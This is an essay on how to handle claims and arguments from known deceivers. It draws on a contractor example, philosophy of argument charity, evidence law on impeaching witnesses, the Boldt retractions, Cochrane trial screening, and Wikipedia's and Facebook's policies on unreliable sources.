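Asking an honest speaker what he meant usually settles the matter. With a deceiver, it works better to ask about the fact itself. If the homeowner asks the contractor whether he was implying that the electrician had checked the cable, he can say that he only mentioned a visit. Camp observes that nobody can directly disprove what a speaker says about his own past intentions. If she asks instead whether the electrician tested the new cable, he can't claim to have meant something else. He can say no, which tells her what she needs to know, or yes, which is a plain lie that one phone call could expose. If he declines to answer, Grice would say that he has openly opted out of cooperating, and she should stop filling in what he leaves unsaid.

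An insinuated threat is harder to pin down. Suppose a contractor tells a homeowner that it would be a shame if the ceiling fell. According to Camp, if she asks "Are you saying that...?", she brings the threat into the open herself and risks the reply "You said it, not me." If she answers "That's not true," she only denies that it would be a shame if the ceiling fell. Camp suggests deliberate literal-mindedness as one option. The homeowner could ask, "Why, what's wrong with the ceiling?" The contractor must then describe a fault that somebody else can look for, drop the subject, or make the threat more openly.

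She should ask the contractor what he meant soon, before he finds out which reading suits him best. Trump's first answer about ISIS is better evidence of what he meant than his later claim of sarcasm, because he had more criticism to escape when he made that claim. She should also write down the contractor's answer, since she may later confuse what he said with what she inferred.

But any question about the cable warns the contractor that she has doubts and gives him time to ask the electrician to support his story. If she can find the electrician's number, she should ring him first and ask what he did on Tuesday.

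## Arguing with someone who argues in bad faith

Suppose the contractor stops insisting that the wiring is dangerous and argues about money instead. "Patching this will cost you $700 a year," he tells the homeowner. "Over ten years that's $7,000. I'll rewire everything for $5,000." As with his earlier argument about cracked insulation, she can check part of this without believing him.

A valid mathematical proof establishes its theorem even if a notorious liar wrote it. Likewise, if a known liar argues that a $5,000 replacement is cheaper than ten years of patching at $700 a year, his customer can check for herself that the patching would total $7,000. She can get the $5,000 price in writing, but she has only his word for the $700. If the true figure is $300, patching costs $3,000 over the decade, and his conclusion is wrong even though his arithmetic is correct.

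### When the speaker's character is relevant

An ad hominem argument attacks a speaker to discredit what the speaker says, and textbooks usually list it as a fallacy. Aikin (2025) accepts in *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments* that a speaker's bad character doesn't make a claim false or a valid argument invalid. But it can discredit a claim that rests on the speaker's word. If a contractor has padded two of your bills, that is a reason to doubt a $700 figure you have only his word for, but it doesn't show that his multiplication is wrong.

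Aikin thinks character can matter even when the speaker has given an argument, because hearers seldom check all of it. If the contractor produces two pages of calculations that the homeowner can't follow, she is trusting him that each step is correct. He may also have left out a fact that would weaken his argument. In Aikin's example, young adults carrying book bags on a campus are probably students, but that inference is weaker if they are wearing visitor badges. If the contractor hasn't mentioned that replacing one bad circuit for $900 would end the need for patching, his argument could mislead her even if all his premises are true.

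Selection can make even evidence that she sees for herself misleading. Suppose the house has 40 cables, and he shows her genuine photographs of three with cracked insulation. She wants to know whether 36 are cracked or only four. If he picked three cables at random, the chance that all three would be cracked is 72 per cent if 36 are cracked and 0.04 per cent if four are, so the photographs would multiply the odds in favour of 36 by nearly 1,800. If he looked for the worst cables, he would have found three cracked ones either way, and the photographs don't change the odds. His honesty therefore matters even though he has shown her nothing false. She can avoid this problem by choosing three cables at random herself and asking another electrician to look at them.

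Aikin nevertheless advises people to avoid ad hominem arguments when they have other evidence. One reason is that people tend to find attacks on their opponents relevant and attacks on their own side unfair. Democratic president Barack Obama complained about ad hominem attacks, and a *Commentary* writer called him the ultimate ad hominem president. The conservative commentator Ann Coulter accuses liberals of relying on such attacks and has mocked Hillary Clinton's legs. Insults also harden opinions. In an experiment Aikin cites, people read a balanced article about nanotechnology, either with or without hostile comments, and those who already had a view became more extreme if they saw the comments. A troll can also provoke an opponent into name-calling, then present it as proof that the opponent has no arguments.

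The homeowner would therefore do better to ask about the $900 repair than to call the contractor a crook. But if a neighbour is about to rely on the $700 figure and nobody else has an estimate, the padded bills are worth mentioning, because the homeowner has no better evidence to offer.

### How much repair an argument deserves

Most arguments are less clearly stated than the contractor's. If he had said only "Old wire eats money, it's got to go," she would have had to work out what the argument was before she could assess it. In his textbook, Michael Scriven told readers in that position to reinterpret a passage slightly, so that it means "something that a sensible person would be more likely to have really meant."

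The philosopher Trudy Govier, in *A New Approach to Charity*, thinks the advice to interpret charitably could mean several things. It could mean only reading carefully, with attention to irony and context, which nobody disputes. It could also mean looking for the best argument anyone could get out of the words, even when the evidence suggests the speaker meant something worse. Govier calls this strong charity and rejects it because it overrides evidence, makes other people's views resemble the reader's own, and leaves no bad arguments to correct. Her own moderate charity is closer to a tie-breaker. If the wording, the context and what the reader knows about the speaker support two readings equally, the reader should choose the one that makes the better argument.

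One of Govier's examples is a remark by James Donnelly, the president of Atomic Energy of Canada, that radioactive waste can be "safely disposed of" deep underground. He could have meant that there is no risk, or that the risk is small and acceptable. Govier would choose the second reading because it makes the claim more likely to be true, but only if she regards Donnelly as sincerely taking part in an argument.

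That condition comes from Govier's account of the purpose of arguing. People who argue are normally trying to give good reasons for what they believe, so a reader may presume that they are until there is evidence otherwise. Given such evidence, even moderate charity no longer applies. Govier sees no reason to extend it to a twenty-second television advertisement or to people who lack all credibility.

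The padded bills don't clearly show which group the contractor belongs to. They show that he will lie for money, but a liar with something to sell may still look for good reasons, because good reasons are persuasive. How he argues is better evidence. Suppose the homeowner mentions the $900 repair and he switches to the resale value of the house, then to her insurance when she answers that. If he keeps his conclusion after she has answered every reason he gave for it, he probably never held it for those reasons. Honest people sometimes do this too, so one switch is weak evidence.

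Johnson would instead reserve charity for a fully expressed argument from a serious arguer on a serious matter. His example of charity going too far concerns William French Smith, Ronald Reagan's nominee for attorney general, who belonged to two clubs that discriminated against women and minorities. Smith told senators in 1981 that membership in an all-male club, the Girl Scouts or the Davis Cup tennis team was not evidence of discrimination. A charitable critic could drop the Scouts and the tennis team as obviously poor comparisons, but that would leave hardly any argument. Johnson supported giving arguers the benefit of the doubt, but he thought Smith should have to answer for the reasoning he had actually used.

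Johnson's test is a poor way to pick out deceivers. A competent swindler can pass it with a polished case about a pension, while an honest person who expresses himself badly fails. Stevens objects that many people argue sloppily because they can't do better, and she thinks dismissing them for it is humiliating. She accepts Johnson's point about trolls and about skilled speakers who don't bother to argue well.

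### Whether a deceiver is owed charity

Stevens (2021) gives two arguments that charity is a moral duty. One, the argument from respect, is that anyone who starts an argument at least pretends to treat the other person as an equal whose reasons might affect the outcome. A listener who then makes no real effort to understand those reasons deceives the other person, because she accepts their respect without returning it.

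The argument from having a voice concerns harm. Stevens cites research in which people felt like valued members of their community when others invited them to argue and sincerely tried to understand them. When a decision ought to take a person's interests into account, letting that person argue but reading the argument uncharitably is like letting someone vote without counting the vote.

Stevens calls the duty pro tanto, meaning that weightier reasons can defeat it, and a speaker's deceit seems to be such a reason. The homeowner treats the contractor badly, in the way Stevens describes, if she invites him to make his case after she has already hired someone else. But a man who offers reasons he knows to be false also exploits his listener's willingness to hear him, and the argument from respect counts against him at least as strongly. In her later paper, Stevens agrees with Govier that charity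 is a mistake towards people who clearly intend to deceive. She still thinks that a listener who rightly refuses charity has something to regret, because the speaker loses a chance to be heard.

The later paper also distinguishes three ways of being charitable. Suppose the contractor says, "A house this age wants new wire."

- **Egocentric charity** looks for a reading that is strong from the listener's point of view. The homeowner hopes to sell the house, so she takes him to mean that buyers will pay more for new wiring. She risks replacing his reason with her own.
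- **Emic charity** looks for a reading that is strong from the speaker's point of view. She considers that he may have seen many old cables fail soon after a repair. She now understands a tradesman's reason, but she may treat it as a fact about him and never ask whether it should persuade her.
- **Complex charity** combines the two. She works out how the matter looks to him, then asks whether his reason, as he understands it, is a good reason for her as well.

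Stevens recommends complex charity for arguments in good faith. With a deceiver, it fails at the emic stage because he may not accept the reason he states. The homeowner could carefully reconstruct the outlook of a tradesman tired of patching old cables when the contractor cares only about the fee. Egocentric charity, despite its faults, has still given her the idea that new wiring might raise the price of the house. She can ask an estate agent about that, but she shouldn't conclude that the contractor had thought of it. Stevens mentions that another theorist, Fabio Paglieri, seems to allow egocentric charity when the listener treats the speaker purely as a source of ideas.

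### Who pays for charity

When someone has already criticised a speaker, a generous reading of the speaker may be unfair to the critic. Lewiński calls this the paradox of charity and illustrates it with graduate students discussing their weekend. One says that it wasn't bad, because "some of us managed to get a ticket" to a sold-out concert. In ordinary conversation "some" suggests at least three people, but in logic one is enough. If only one student got in and a friend objects to the claim, an outsider who reads "some" as "at least one" makes the claim true but makes the friend look pedantic or confused. Reading it as "at least three" vindicates the friend but makes the claim false, so neither reading is charitable to both.

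Lewiński's solution is to require less charity. The people arguing don't owe it to each other, though they mustn't adopt implausible readings. An outside judge should use it only when nothing else settles the meaning, and should then favor the person defending a claim in a constructive discussion, or the critic in a discussion meant to test claims. A deliberately vague speaker gets no charity, because he may hope to convey a strong claim and retreat to a weak one under pressure. If the contractor says that "some" of the cables are cracked and the electrician replies that he found only one, the homeowner is testing a sales pitch, so she should read "some" as the electrician does, to mean more than one.

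Lewiński considers the argument "Don't trust him, he's a liar." If "liar" means someone who has lied at least once, the premise is easy to prove but is a weak reason for distrust. If it means a habitual liar, the premise is a much better reason, but the speaker needs much more evidence for it. A critic therefore can't choose a reading that suits both the accuser and the accused.

Speakers can also demand charity as a defence. In *The Charitability Gap*, Lockard (2023) argues that when philosophers criticise a text as racist or sexist, colleagues' requests for a more charitable reading can silence them. She adds that these requests fall disproportionately on philosophers who are already marginalised. Stevens draws on Lockard's earlier work to explain how the silencing happens. The request sets the objection aside without showing what is wrong with it, and leaves the objector to find a version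 of the argument that survives. If she can't find one, she looks slow or spiteful.

A request for charity is sometimes justified, and Lockard is reluctant to give up charity entirely. But a deceiver can easily make one too. If the homeowner says that the $700 figure looks invented, the contractor can accuse her of twisting his words instead of defending the figure. She can then ask him how he arrived at the number, without having to defend her reading of his words.

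Flowerree, in *Interpretation under Oppression*, raises the broader objection that charity can lead to injustice against third parties. Thomas Aquinas held that people should interpret doubtful conduct for the best and accept that they will sometimes be wrong, because punishing the innocent is worse than failing to punish the guilty. Flowerree replies that the risk of wronging the person under judgement is not the only thing at stake. Flowerree is concerned with power imbalances and oppression, but the objection also applies to a deceiver's audience. If the homeowner excuses the contractor in front of her neighbours, they may hire him. Aquinas's rule wouldn't require her to excuse him, though, since it makes an exception where there are clear signs of wickedness.

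### The iron man

Many people recommend "steelmanning", which means stating an opponent's position in its strongest form before answering it. It is the opposite of attacking a straw man, a weak position that the opponent doesn't hold. Aikin and Casey (2016), in *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue*, argue that improving an opponent's argument can also be a fallacy, which they call the iron man.

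*Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), the conference version of their paper, grants that there are good reasons to improve other people's arguments. Arguing against a strong opponent is better for finding the truth, and generous readings can help neglected groups be heard. A teacher who turns a student's clumsy objection into a good one shows him how to improve. The fallacy lies in how people use the improved version.

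The main example comes from a 2012 television interview. Lesley Stahl of CBS asked Eric Cantor, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, how his party could invoke Ronald Reagan while refusing ever to raise taxes, when Reagan had raised them. As the paper tells it, Cantor denied that Reagan had done so, and his spokesman interrupted to say that Stahl had her facts wrong, though she was right. A blogger, Jim Hoft, then defended Cantor by pointing out that the top rate of income tax fell from 70 to 28 per cent under Reagan. The claim that Reagan cut taxes on balance is much easier to defend, but the dispute was about whether he had ever raised them. Hoft used the easier claim to accuse Stahl of dishonesty, so by improving Cantor's position he distorted hers. A Democrat would have done the same by claiming that Bill Clinton, when he denied the affair with Monica Lewinsky, meant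 only that a president's private life is nobody's business.

The paper offers four rough criteria. Improving an argument is a fallacy when

1. the argument is clearly unlikely to be relevant or successful;
2. improving and answering it would clearly take more time than there is, and more important issues are waiting;
3. answering this speaker in these circumstances would clearly encourage more bad arguments, even if there is time and the argument may be relevant; or
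4. the improved version makes earlier critics look as if they had attacked a straw man.

None of these is about honesty, but the last two often apply to deceivers. If the homeowner's brother reinterprets each of the contractor's claims as something sensible, the contractor has no reason to be careful about the next one, and the electrician who contradicted the original claim begins to look unreasonable.

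People also judge a speaker by how sensible his claims sound, as they did in the experiments about Michael and his cough remedies. So an audience that hears an improved version of a deceiver's claim, and thinks that version is his, will probably trust him more than he deserves. They may learn something true about taxes or wiring from the improved argument, but if they then rely on him for the next claim, which nobody has improved, they may lose more than they gained.

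### Examining the claim without crediting the speaker

The homeowner can get most of the benefit of steelmanning by asking what the best case for rewiring would be, without assuming that the contractor has made it. *A New Approach to Charity* discusses Jonathan Adler's argument that people should state arguments at their strongest because this tests the conclusion more severely, and so is more likely to reveal a flaw in the whole line of reasoning. Govier answers that finding out whether a conclusion is true doesn't require interpreting anyone's argument. An inquirer should instead consider everything she knows for and against the conclusion.

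This is a good objection to Adler's reason for reading people charitably. It is also sound advice for dealing with a deceiver, whose claim may be worth investigating even when his argument isn't. The homeowner can ask the electrician what repairs usually cost on wiring of that age, and ask her insurer whether old cable affects her cover. If repairs cost $300 a year and her cover isn't affected, she has tested the case for rewiring more thoroughly than she could have by improving the contractor's argument. If the insurer is about to refuse cover for houses with that kind of cable, she has a strong reason to rewire, but the contractor deserves no credit for it because he never mentioned it.

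She can then tell her neighbours that the contractor's figure was wrong and that there is a separate argument about insurance which he didn't make. The electrician's criticism of the figure still holds, and nobody has to pretend that the contractor reasoned well.

The separation can fail if the contractor hears about it. Lewiński imagines a vague arguer who, when someone else improves his argument, says he had been trying to say that all along. So, as with his ambiguous remarks, the homeowner should record the contractor's own reasons before she mentions the insurer. If she later complains about him to a licensing board, she will need his argument exactly as he gave it, because improving it would hide the evidence against him.

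Building the best case also takes time. The contractor can say in a minute that the roof, the boiler and the drains all need replacing, and she could spend a week looking for good reasons to agree. As with the wiring inspection, the claims worth looking into are mostly those she had reason to check before he spoke, such as one about a boiler that nobody has serviced for ten years.

### Refusing to argue

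She may also decide not to argue with him at all. Stevens's argument from respect applies to people who freely enter an argument or have some other duty to enter one. Stevens notes that demanding charity from people who don't want to argue can be a dishonest way of discrediting them. An open refusal avoids the deception Stevens objects to, in which someone appears to listen but doesn't intend to consider what the other person says.

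Stevens also recognises a right to self-protection. Anyone who understands a view from the inside risks adopting it, and some speakers exploit this. Her example is "red-pilling", in which the American radical right immerses recruits in its outlook until it replaces their own. The danger is greatest when the speaker is much more skilled than the listener. The homeowner knows nothing about wiring, so she is at a similar disadvantage if the contractor talks to her for an hour at her kitchen table. She can refuse the conversation, ask for his reasons in writing, and show them to the electrician.

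Stevens allows that it can be right to argue with someone without being open to persuasion yourself, for instance to talk them out of a harmful belief when taking their arguments seriously would be risky. But she insists that this still wrongs them. If the homeowner only wants a refund for the padded hours and has resolved to ignore everything the contractor says about wiring, she can avoid that wrong by telling him so.

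Refusing to hear an argument doesn't refute it. Aikin describes how people use insults to drive opponents out of a discussion and then claim to have won it. The homeowner would do something similar if she sent the contractor away and told the neighbours that he had no answer. But she can truthfully say that she stopped listening because he had padded her bills, and that she has asked someone else about the wiring.

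## Rules that courts, science and publishers apply to proven deceivers

The homeowner can decide what to do about the contractor as each problem comes up. Courts, medical journals and publishers work by rules because they meet deceivers too often to decide case by case, and because many people depend on their decisions. The rules must specify what proves deceit, how far to distrust the person's other statements, who must supply new evidence, and whether that distrust ever ends.

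### False in one thing, false in everything

Suppose the homeowner sues the contractor over his bills. He swears that he worked all twelve hours, but a neighbour's camera shows him leaving after eight hours. He also swears that she agreed to his hourly rate by phone, and nobody else heard the call. Under an old legal maxim, *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* ("false in one thing, false in everything"), the jurors would reject his account of the call because he lied about the hours.

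*Kinard v. United States*, a 1980 decision from the District of Columbia, traces the maxim to the common-law rule that convicted felons could not testify. Perjury was a felony, so a witness who lied under oath seemed to belong in the same group. Early judges also argued that people presume a witness is truthful only until he shows that he is capable of perjury. This argument is a good reason to stop taking the contractor's word, but it doesn't show that his account of the call is false.

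Judges gradually turned the maxim into an inference that jurors may draw if they wish. In *Finley v. Hunt*, a Mississippi case of 1878, the trial judge had told jurors that if the plaintiff or his main witness had testified falsely on any material matter, that person deserved no credit on anything else. Chalmers held that this was an error because the maxim was only advice to be careful. In 1938, the Supreme Court of New Jersey rejected an instruction that jurors could disregard any witness who had told conflicting stories. It called the maxim "a permissible inference that the jury may or may not draw" once they are convinced that a witness tried to mislead them about something material.

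The lie also has to be deliberate. A dissenting judge in *Turner v. State*, another Mississippi case, quoted an earlier ruling that jurors must find the false swearing was done "willfully, knowingly, and corruptly". He added that previous decisions had called the doctrine "dangerous" and "exploded". A compulsory rule would be dangerous, since a man may lie about why he was in the street at midnight and still have seen the shooting. Jurors can apply bounded distrust to him, but if a judge ordered them to ignore him, they would lose the true part of his testimony as well as the false.

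Once the maxim is optional, it seems to add little. John Henry Wigmore, the leading American scholar of evidence law, called it worthless, partly because jurors could already do what it permits. In *Kinard*, two police officers' accounts differed, and the trial judge refused to read the maxim to the jury. The defence lawyer was still free to argue that the conflict made the officers hard to believe, and he did, but the jurors convicted his client of attempted petty larceny.

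### Dishonesty before the trial

The maxim deals with lies told in the witness box. American federal courts apply Rules 608 and 609 of the Federal Rules of Evidence to earlier dishonesty. Suppose the contractor is a witness in a lawsuit about a car accident, and the opposing lawyer has heard about the padded bills.

Under Rule 608, that lawyer may call people to testify that the contractor has a reputation for lying, or that in their opinion he is a liar. The side that called him may offer evidence of his honesty only after such an attack, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *Annotations and Comments*. The court therefore gives him something like the presumptive right to trust, since nobody has to vouch for him first.

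The lawyer may also ask the contractor about the bills during cross-examination if the judge agrees that they bear on his truthfulness. But if the contractor denies padding them, the lawyer cannot produce the invoices to prove it, because the *Federal Rules of Evidence* bar outside evidence of specific past conduct offered to attack a witness's character for truthfulness. Without this limit, a trial about a car accident could get sidetracked by a dispute over a kitchen ceiling. The limit also means that a witness who lies convincingly about his past lies may get away with it.

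Judges disagree about which misconduct bears on truthfulness. Stetson University (2023) describes three approaches. The broad approach counts almost any conduct that shows bad character, while the narrow one counts only conduct that directly involves lying or deception. The middle approach also counts taking from other people, in violation of their rights, for personal advantage. The contractor's padded bills would count under all three. Stealing copper pipe from a building site would count under the broad and middle approaches, and a drunken fight only under the broad one. The narrow approach fits the evidence about liars best, because starting fights doesn't show whether a man tells the truth.

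Under Rule 609, the judge must generally let jurors hear about a witness's criminal conviction if the crime involved dishonesty or a false statement. Other serious convictions have to pass a test, which is stricter when the witness is the defendant in a criminal trial. In that case, what the conviction shows about his truthfulness must outweigh the prejudice it may cause. Northeastern Law Magazine's *In My Opinion* objects that courts treat every serious crime as a sign of dishonesty, on the dubious theory that a lawbreaker has "lied" to society. Pennsylvania avoids this problem because its own *Rule 609. Impeachment by Evidence of a Criminal Conviction* admits only convictions for crimes of dishonesty or false statement.

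The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, reviewed the case law and found that many courts had misapplied the test for admitting defendants' past convictions. They had admitted convictions that resembled the crime charged or were likely to inflame the jury. Jurors are supposed to use a past conviction only to judge whether the defendant is lying, but if they hear that a man accused of robbery has robbed before, they may conclude that he did it again. Appeals seldom correct such rulings, because a defendant can appeal the ruling only if he testifies. Some defendants stay silent to keep their records from the jury, which then never hears their testimony.

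The committee voted 7 to 2 to require that the value of such a conviction "substantially" outweigh the prejudice. In September 2026 the U.S. Courts (2026) published a recommendation that the judiciary's governing body approve the change and send it to the Supreme Court. The proposal does not change the rule on crimes of dishonesty.

Rule 609 sets a stricter test for admitting a conviction, even one for fraud, once more than ten years have passed since the conviction or the release from prison, whichever came later. The rule has never specified when the ten years end, and courts have used the date of the indictment, the first day of the trial and the day the witness testifies. The committee proposes the first day of the trial, which it considers the hardest date to manipulate. The limit does not restore a witness's reputation, and a judge can still admit a twelve-year-old fraud conviction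 if it is informative enough about the witness.

### What happens to a fabricator's other papers

A juror can at least watch a lying witness answer questions, but readers of a medical journal usually see only the finished paper and may be unable to check whether its patients existed. Journals faced this difficulty with Joachim Boldt, a German anaesthetist once regarded as a leading authority on hydroxyethyl starch, a fluid doctors use to restore a patient's blood volume.

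Boldt's misconduct came to light in 2010. *Fate of Articles That Warranted Retraction Due to Ethical Concerns* recounts that a regional medical association told journals in February 2011 that 88 of his articles lacked approval from an ethics board. The editors of the 18 journals involved said they would retract them. The missing approvals did not prove that he had invented anything, since a study without ethical approval can still report true results, but a missing approval is much easier to establish than a false measurement.

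The hospital in Ludwigshafen where Boldt had worked later found that patient records were missing for most of his studies, and it found evidence of fraud where records existed. In 2018 the University of Giessen, an earlier employer, recommended that journals retract every article for which he was the responsible author, "even in the absence of explicit falsification." Journals acted slowly. Retraction Watch's *The new retraction record holder is a German anesthesiologist, with 184* (2023) reports that one journal cited the university's recommendation when it retracted a 1988 paper on heart surgery. Retraction Watch's *Now, 240* reports that by 2026 Boldt had more retractions than any other author.

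The university's recommendation reversed the burden of proof. Normally, somebody who wants a paper retracted has to show what is wrong with it. For Boldt's papers, the lack of any known fault was no longer a defence, and evidence that could defend a trial from the 1980s may no longer exist. Some honest work may have been retracted too, including the work of co-authors who had done nothing wrong.

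Martin Tramèr, a former editor of the *European Journal of Anaesthesiology*, objects that the retractions have gone too far. In February 2026 the journal retracted eight articles that he and his colleagues had decided not to retract 15 years earlier. He asks whether every sentence Boldt ever wrote must be removed from the literature, even a letter to the editor. Three of the eight articles were reviews that Boldt had written alone, and one of these relied on key studies that journals had since retracted. That is a good reason to retract a review, because even a well-reasoned review depends on its evidence, but it would not justify retracting a letter that contains only an argument.

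Boldt's papers had obscured a danger of starch. Analyses that combined the available trials had found that starch made no overall difference to survival. According to *Reporting bias in trials of volume resuscitation with hydroxyethyl starch*, when researchers left out seven studies by Boldt's group, death was significantly more common among patients who received starch.

Doctors needed new evidence from other people to settle whether starch was safe, because arguing about Boldt's character could not settle it. *Starch Wars* describes a Scandinavian trial of 798 patients with severe sepsis, in which more of those given starch died within 90 days. A trial of 7,000 patients in Australia and New Zealand found no difference in deaths, but more of the starch patients needed treatment for failing kidneys.

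### Screening trials without accusing anyone

Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, introduced a policy in 2021 for studies that raise serious questions about the trustworthiness of their data or findings. The policy applies whether the cause is misconduct or honest error. Cochrane's *Why systematic reviewers should lead the charge for research integrity* says that such a study should contribute nothing to a review's results. Reviewers also exclude retracted studies whatever the reason for the retraction, because publishers may leave reasons out of their notices to avoid legal disputes. Cochrane describes the purpose of retraction as correcting the literature, not punishing authors.

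Many unreliable trials have never been retracted. Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025), in *INSPECT-SR*, present a tool for finding them, which works as follows.

1. A reviewer answers up to 21 questions in four groups. They cover notices published after the trial, how the researchers ran and registered it, its text and figures, and its results.
2. She rates each group as raising no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns, and then rates the whole trial.
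3. She excludes a trial that raises serious concerns. If it raises only some, she runs the analysis with and without it to see whether the conclusion changes.

Two reviewers should do this separately and then compare answers. Most of the questions have nothing to do with the researchers' past. One is whether any reported averages are impossible. If ten patients each give a whole-number pain score, for example, their average must be a multiple of 0.1, so a reported average of 3.47 can't be right.

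One question does cover whether the same team's other studies have been retracted or have raised concern. A "yes" doesn't settle the rating, but it gives a reviewer reason to look harder at this trial, whereas under the Giessen recommendation she would need to check only for Boldt's name. Wilkinson and colleagues also say that the tool is not a test for fraud and that raising a concern is not an accusation. They advise reviewers to ask a trial's authors to resolve doubts, which gives honest researchers a chance to produce the missing evidence.

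Screening of this kind changes conclusions. In *Trustworthiness assessment as an inclusion criterion*, Weeks, Cuthbert and Alfirevic (2023) applied an earlier set of questions to 375 trials. They removed 95, which affected 14 of 18 reviews, and judged that six needed updating because of important differences. Their removal of the 95 trials doesn't show that those trials were false. In *Assessing the feasibility and impact of clinical trial trustworthiness checks*, Wilkinson et al. (2024) had concerns about roughly one trial in three, but warned that some checks were hard to perform and might have made them too sceptical.

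Reviewers have often paid little attention to authors' records. Zaw, Heathers and Meyerowitz-Katz (2026), in *Research integrity within systematic reviews*, searched 9,323 Cochrane reviews for work by 281 people with at least 24 entries in a database of retractions and corrections. They found 32 reviews that included such work in their analyses. Only six of these tested how the results changed without suspect papers, and only one did so because of possible fraud. The count of 32 may be too high, since the list contains very common names, such as Wei Li and Yan Liu, and a name search can confuse one researcher with another. Zaw and colleagues cross-checked similar names, but a reviewer should still confirm whose record she is reading before she holds it against anyone.

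A conclusion can hold even when a study behind it is proven bad. In 2026 Cochrane began adding notes to its reviews that include retracted papers, just under 1 per cent of roughly 9,500. Retraction Watch's *New system for flagging retracted papers finds scores of them* describes a review of fertility drugs that had included four papers since retracted. The reviewers found that removing the four papers left the overall findings unchanged. Cochrane has set no threshold for retracting a whole review. Some of the people it consulted would retract a review if 15 per cent of its data came from retracted work, while others wanted more than half.

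### Wikipedia's editors and their sources

Wikipedia treats its volunteer editors more generously than it treats the publications they cite. Under its guideline "Assume good faith", editors should assume that other editors are trying to help, even when their changes do harm. They can stop assuming this when there is obvious evidence to the contrary, such as vandalism.

Under the guideline, editors should assume that a stranger is sincere, but they don't have to believe what he writes. Another policy requires that readers be able to check claims against published sources, so an editor can assume that a newcomer means well and still delete his sentence because he gave no source for it. She can also be generous because the site keeps every earlier version of a page and she can undo a bad change in seconds. If somebody keeps doing damage, administrators can block him for a day or indefinitely,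 and he can appeal.

Wikipedia's editors are less patient with newspapers. In February 2017, after a public discussion, they decided that the *Daily Mail*, a right-leaning British newspaper, was generally unreliable. They cited poor fact-checking, sensationalism and fabrication, and generally prohibited its use as a source, especially where better ones exist. They allowed a few exceptions, such as using the paper as a source about itself. In 2018 they imposed similar restrictions on two American outlets, the right-wing Breitbart News and the left-wing Occupy Democrats.

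The *Mail* replied that it and its website had published more than half a million stories in the previous year, and that the press regulator had upheld only two complaints of inaccuracy against each. Neither these figures nor the examples that Wikipedia's editors collected give the paper's error rate, because nobody had complained about or checked most of the stories, and the editors were looking for the worst ones.

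The decision is easier to defend as a requirement that editors do extra work. An editor who wants to use a claim from the *Mail* must find it in a better source, and she usually can if the claim is true and important. The restriction has no end date, and editors kept it when they reconsidered it in 2019.

### Penalties for repeat misinformers

From 2016, Facebook paid outside organisations to check posts. When they rated a post false, the company showed it to fewer people and attached a warning. If a page or website repeatedly shared false material, Facebook reduced the reach of everything it posted and restricted its advertising income. In 2021 the company began reducing the reach of individual users who repeatedly shared false material too. NBC News reported in 2020 that two false ratings within 90 days were enough to make a page a repeat offender, so an old rating eventually stopped counting.

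The penalty did not require proof that the offender was lying. A grandmother who believed every false story she shared could lose her audience, just like someone who invented such stories for money. This makes sense as a way of protecting readers, who are equally misinformed either way. But the penalty also applied to her true posts, including those on unrelated subjects such as gardening. A publisher could escape it by correcting a post or persuading the fact-checkers that they were wrong.

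The penalties seem to have reduced the audience for repeat offenders. Emmanuel Vincent, Héloïse Théro and Shaden Shabayek, who studied groups and websites on Facebook, reported in 2022 that engagement with each post or article fell significantly after a source had shared two or more false links. Engagement measures how many people reacted to the material, so the result doesn't show whether they held fewer false beliefs or whether the penalised sources became more careful.

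People on both sides of American politics accused the company of bias. NBC News reported from leaked documents that staff had removed ratings of "false" from the records of some conservative pages. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's owner, Meta, said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and announced that the company would end the programme in the United States, which it did that April. Meta replaced it with Community Notes, in which users write corrections that appear once people who usually disagree have rated them helpful. A note adds context to a single post and carries no penalty, so even many notes on a page's past posts don't reduce the reach of its next one.

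### Why distrust spreads further in some places

The table compares the rules.

| | What proves deceit | How far distrust spreads | Who supplies fresh evidence | Whether the mark expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal courts | A deliberate lie at trial, or past dishonesty | As far as jurors think right | The side relying on the witness | Stricter test for convictions after ten years |
| Journals, for Boldt | Official investigations | Every paper he was responsible for | Independent researchers | No |
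| Cochrane | A retraction or serious concerns; intent is irrelevant | That trial, with a closer look at the team's others | The trial's authors, when reviewers ask | No fixed term |
| Wikipedia, for editors | Obvious evidence, such as vandalism | That editor's work | The editor, on appeal | Depends on the block |
| Wikipedia, for the *Daily Mail* | Editors' agreement about its record | Nearly everything it publishes | Whoever wants to use the claim | Only if editors reverse the decision |
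| Facebook in the US, before 2025 | Repeated false ratings; intent is irrelevant | Everything the offender posts | The offender, by correcting or disputing a rating | Yes, as old ratings lapse |

One might expect distrust to spread less widely where checking is cheap. Anyone who receives an unchecked claim from a known deceiver can believe it, discard it or check it. Let p be the probability that the claim is false, H the harm of relying on it if it is false, V the value lost by discarding it if it is true, and c the cost of a check that always gives the right answer. Believing the claim costs pH on average and discarding it costs (1 − p)V, so checking is the best choice when

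c < pH and c < (1 − p)V.

Suppose half of a deceiver's claims are false, believing a false claim loses 100 points, and discarding a true one loses 20. On average, believing a claim loses 50 points and discarding it loses 10. If checking a claim takes 5 points, the check is worth making, and his true claims can still be used. If it takes 30, it is better to discard everything he says, including the half that is true.

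Wikipedia fits this pattern. Its editors can easily inspect and undo one another's changes, so they judge each change individually, but they can't repeat a newspaper's interviews, so they reject nearly everything an unreliable newspaper prints. Boldt's case fits too, because nobody could check trials whose records had disappeared. Cochrane's reviewers fall in between. First-time users of INSPECT-SR took a median of 45 minutes per trial, which is short enough for reviewers to examine a suspect team's other trials individually.

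The difficulty of checking doesn't explain how courts treat liars. Checking what a witness says about a private telephone call may be impossible, and checking his past is so slow that Rule 608 forbids lawyers to prove it with outside evidence. Yet courts leave jurors free to believe a proven liar about everything else. A better explanation is that courts often can't replace the witness. If he is the only person who saw the shooting, V may be as high as 100, so discarding his evidence loses 50 on average instead of 10. It then makes sense to hear him and look for anything that confirms or contradicts him. Cochrane, by contrast, can usually leave out one trial and use others, and a Wikipedia editor can cite another newspaper.

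Facebook's case shows that the difficulty of checking doesn't determine the rule by itself. Fact-checkers could examine only a tiny share of its posts, and the company applied distrust broadly, as the formula would predict. In 2025 it dropped the penalties, although checking all those posts was still hard. Political pressure and the company's view of free expression presumably mattered more.

How much the homeowner loses by ignoring the contractor depends on what he tells her. If he says the wiring is dangerous, she loses little, because she can ask an electrician instead. But if he says he nicked a cable before plastering over it, he may be the only person who knows where it is. She should ask him to mark the place on the wall and have somebody open the plaster there.

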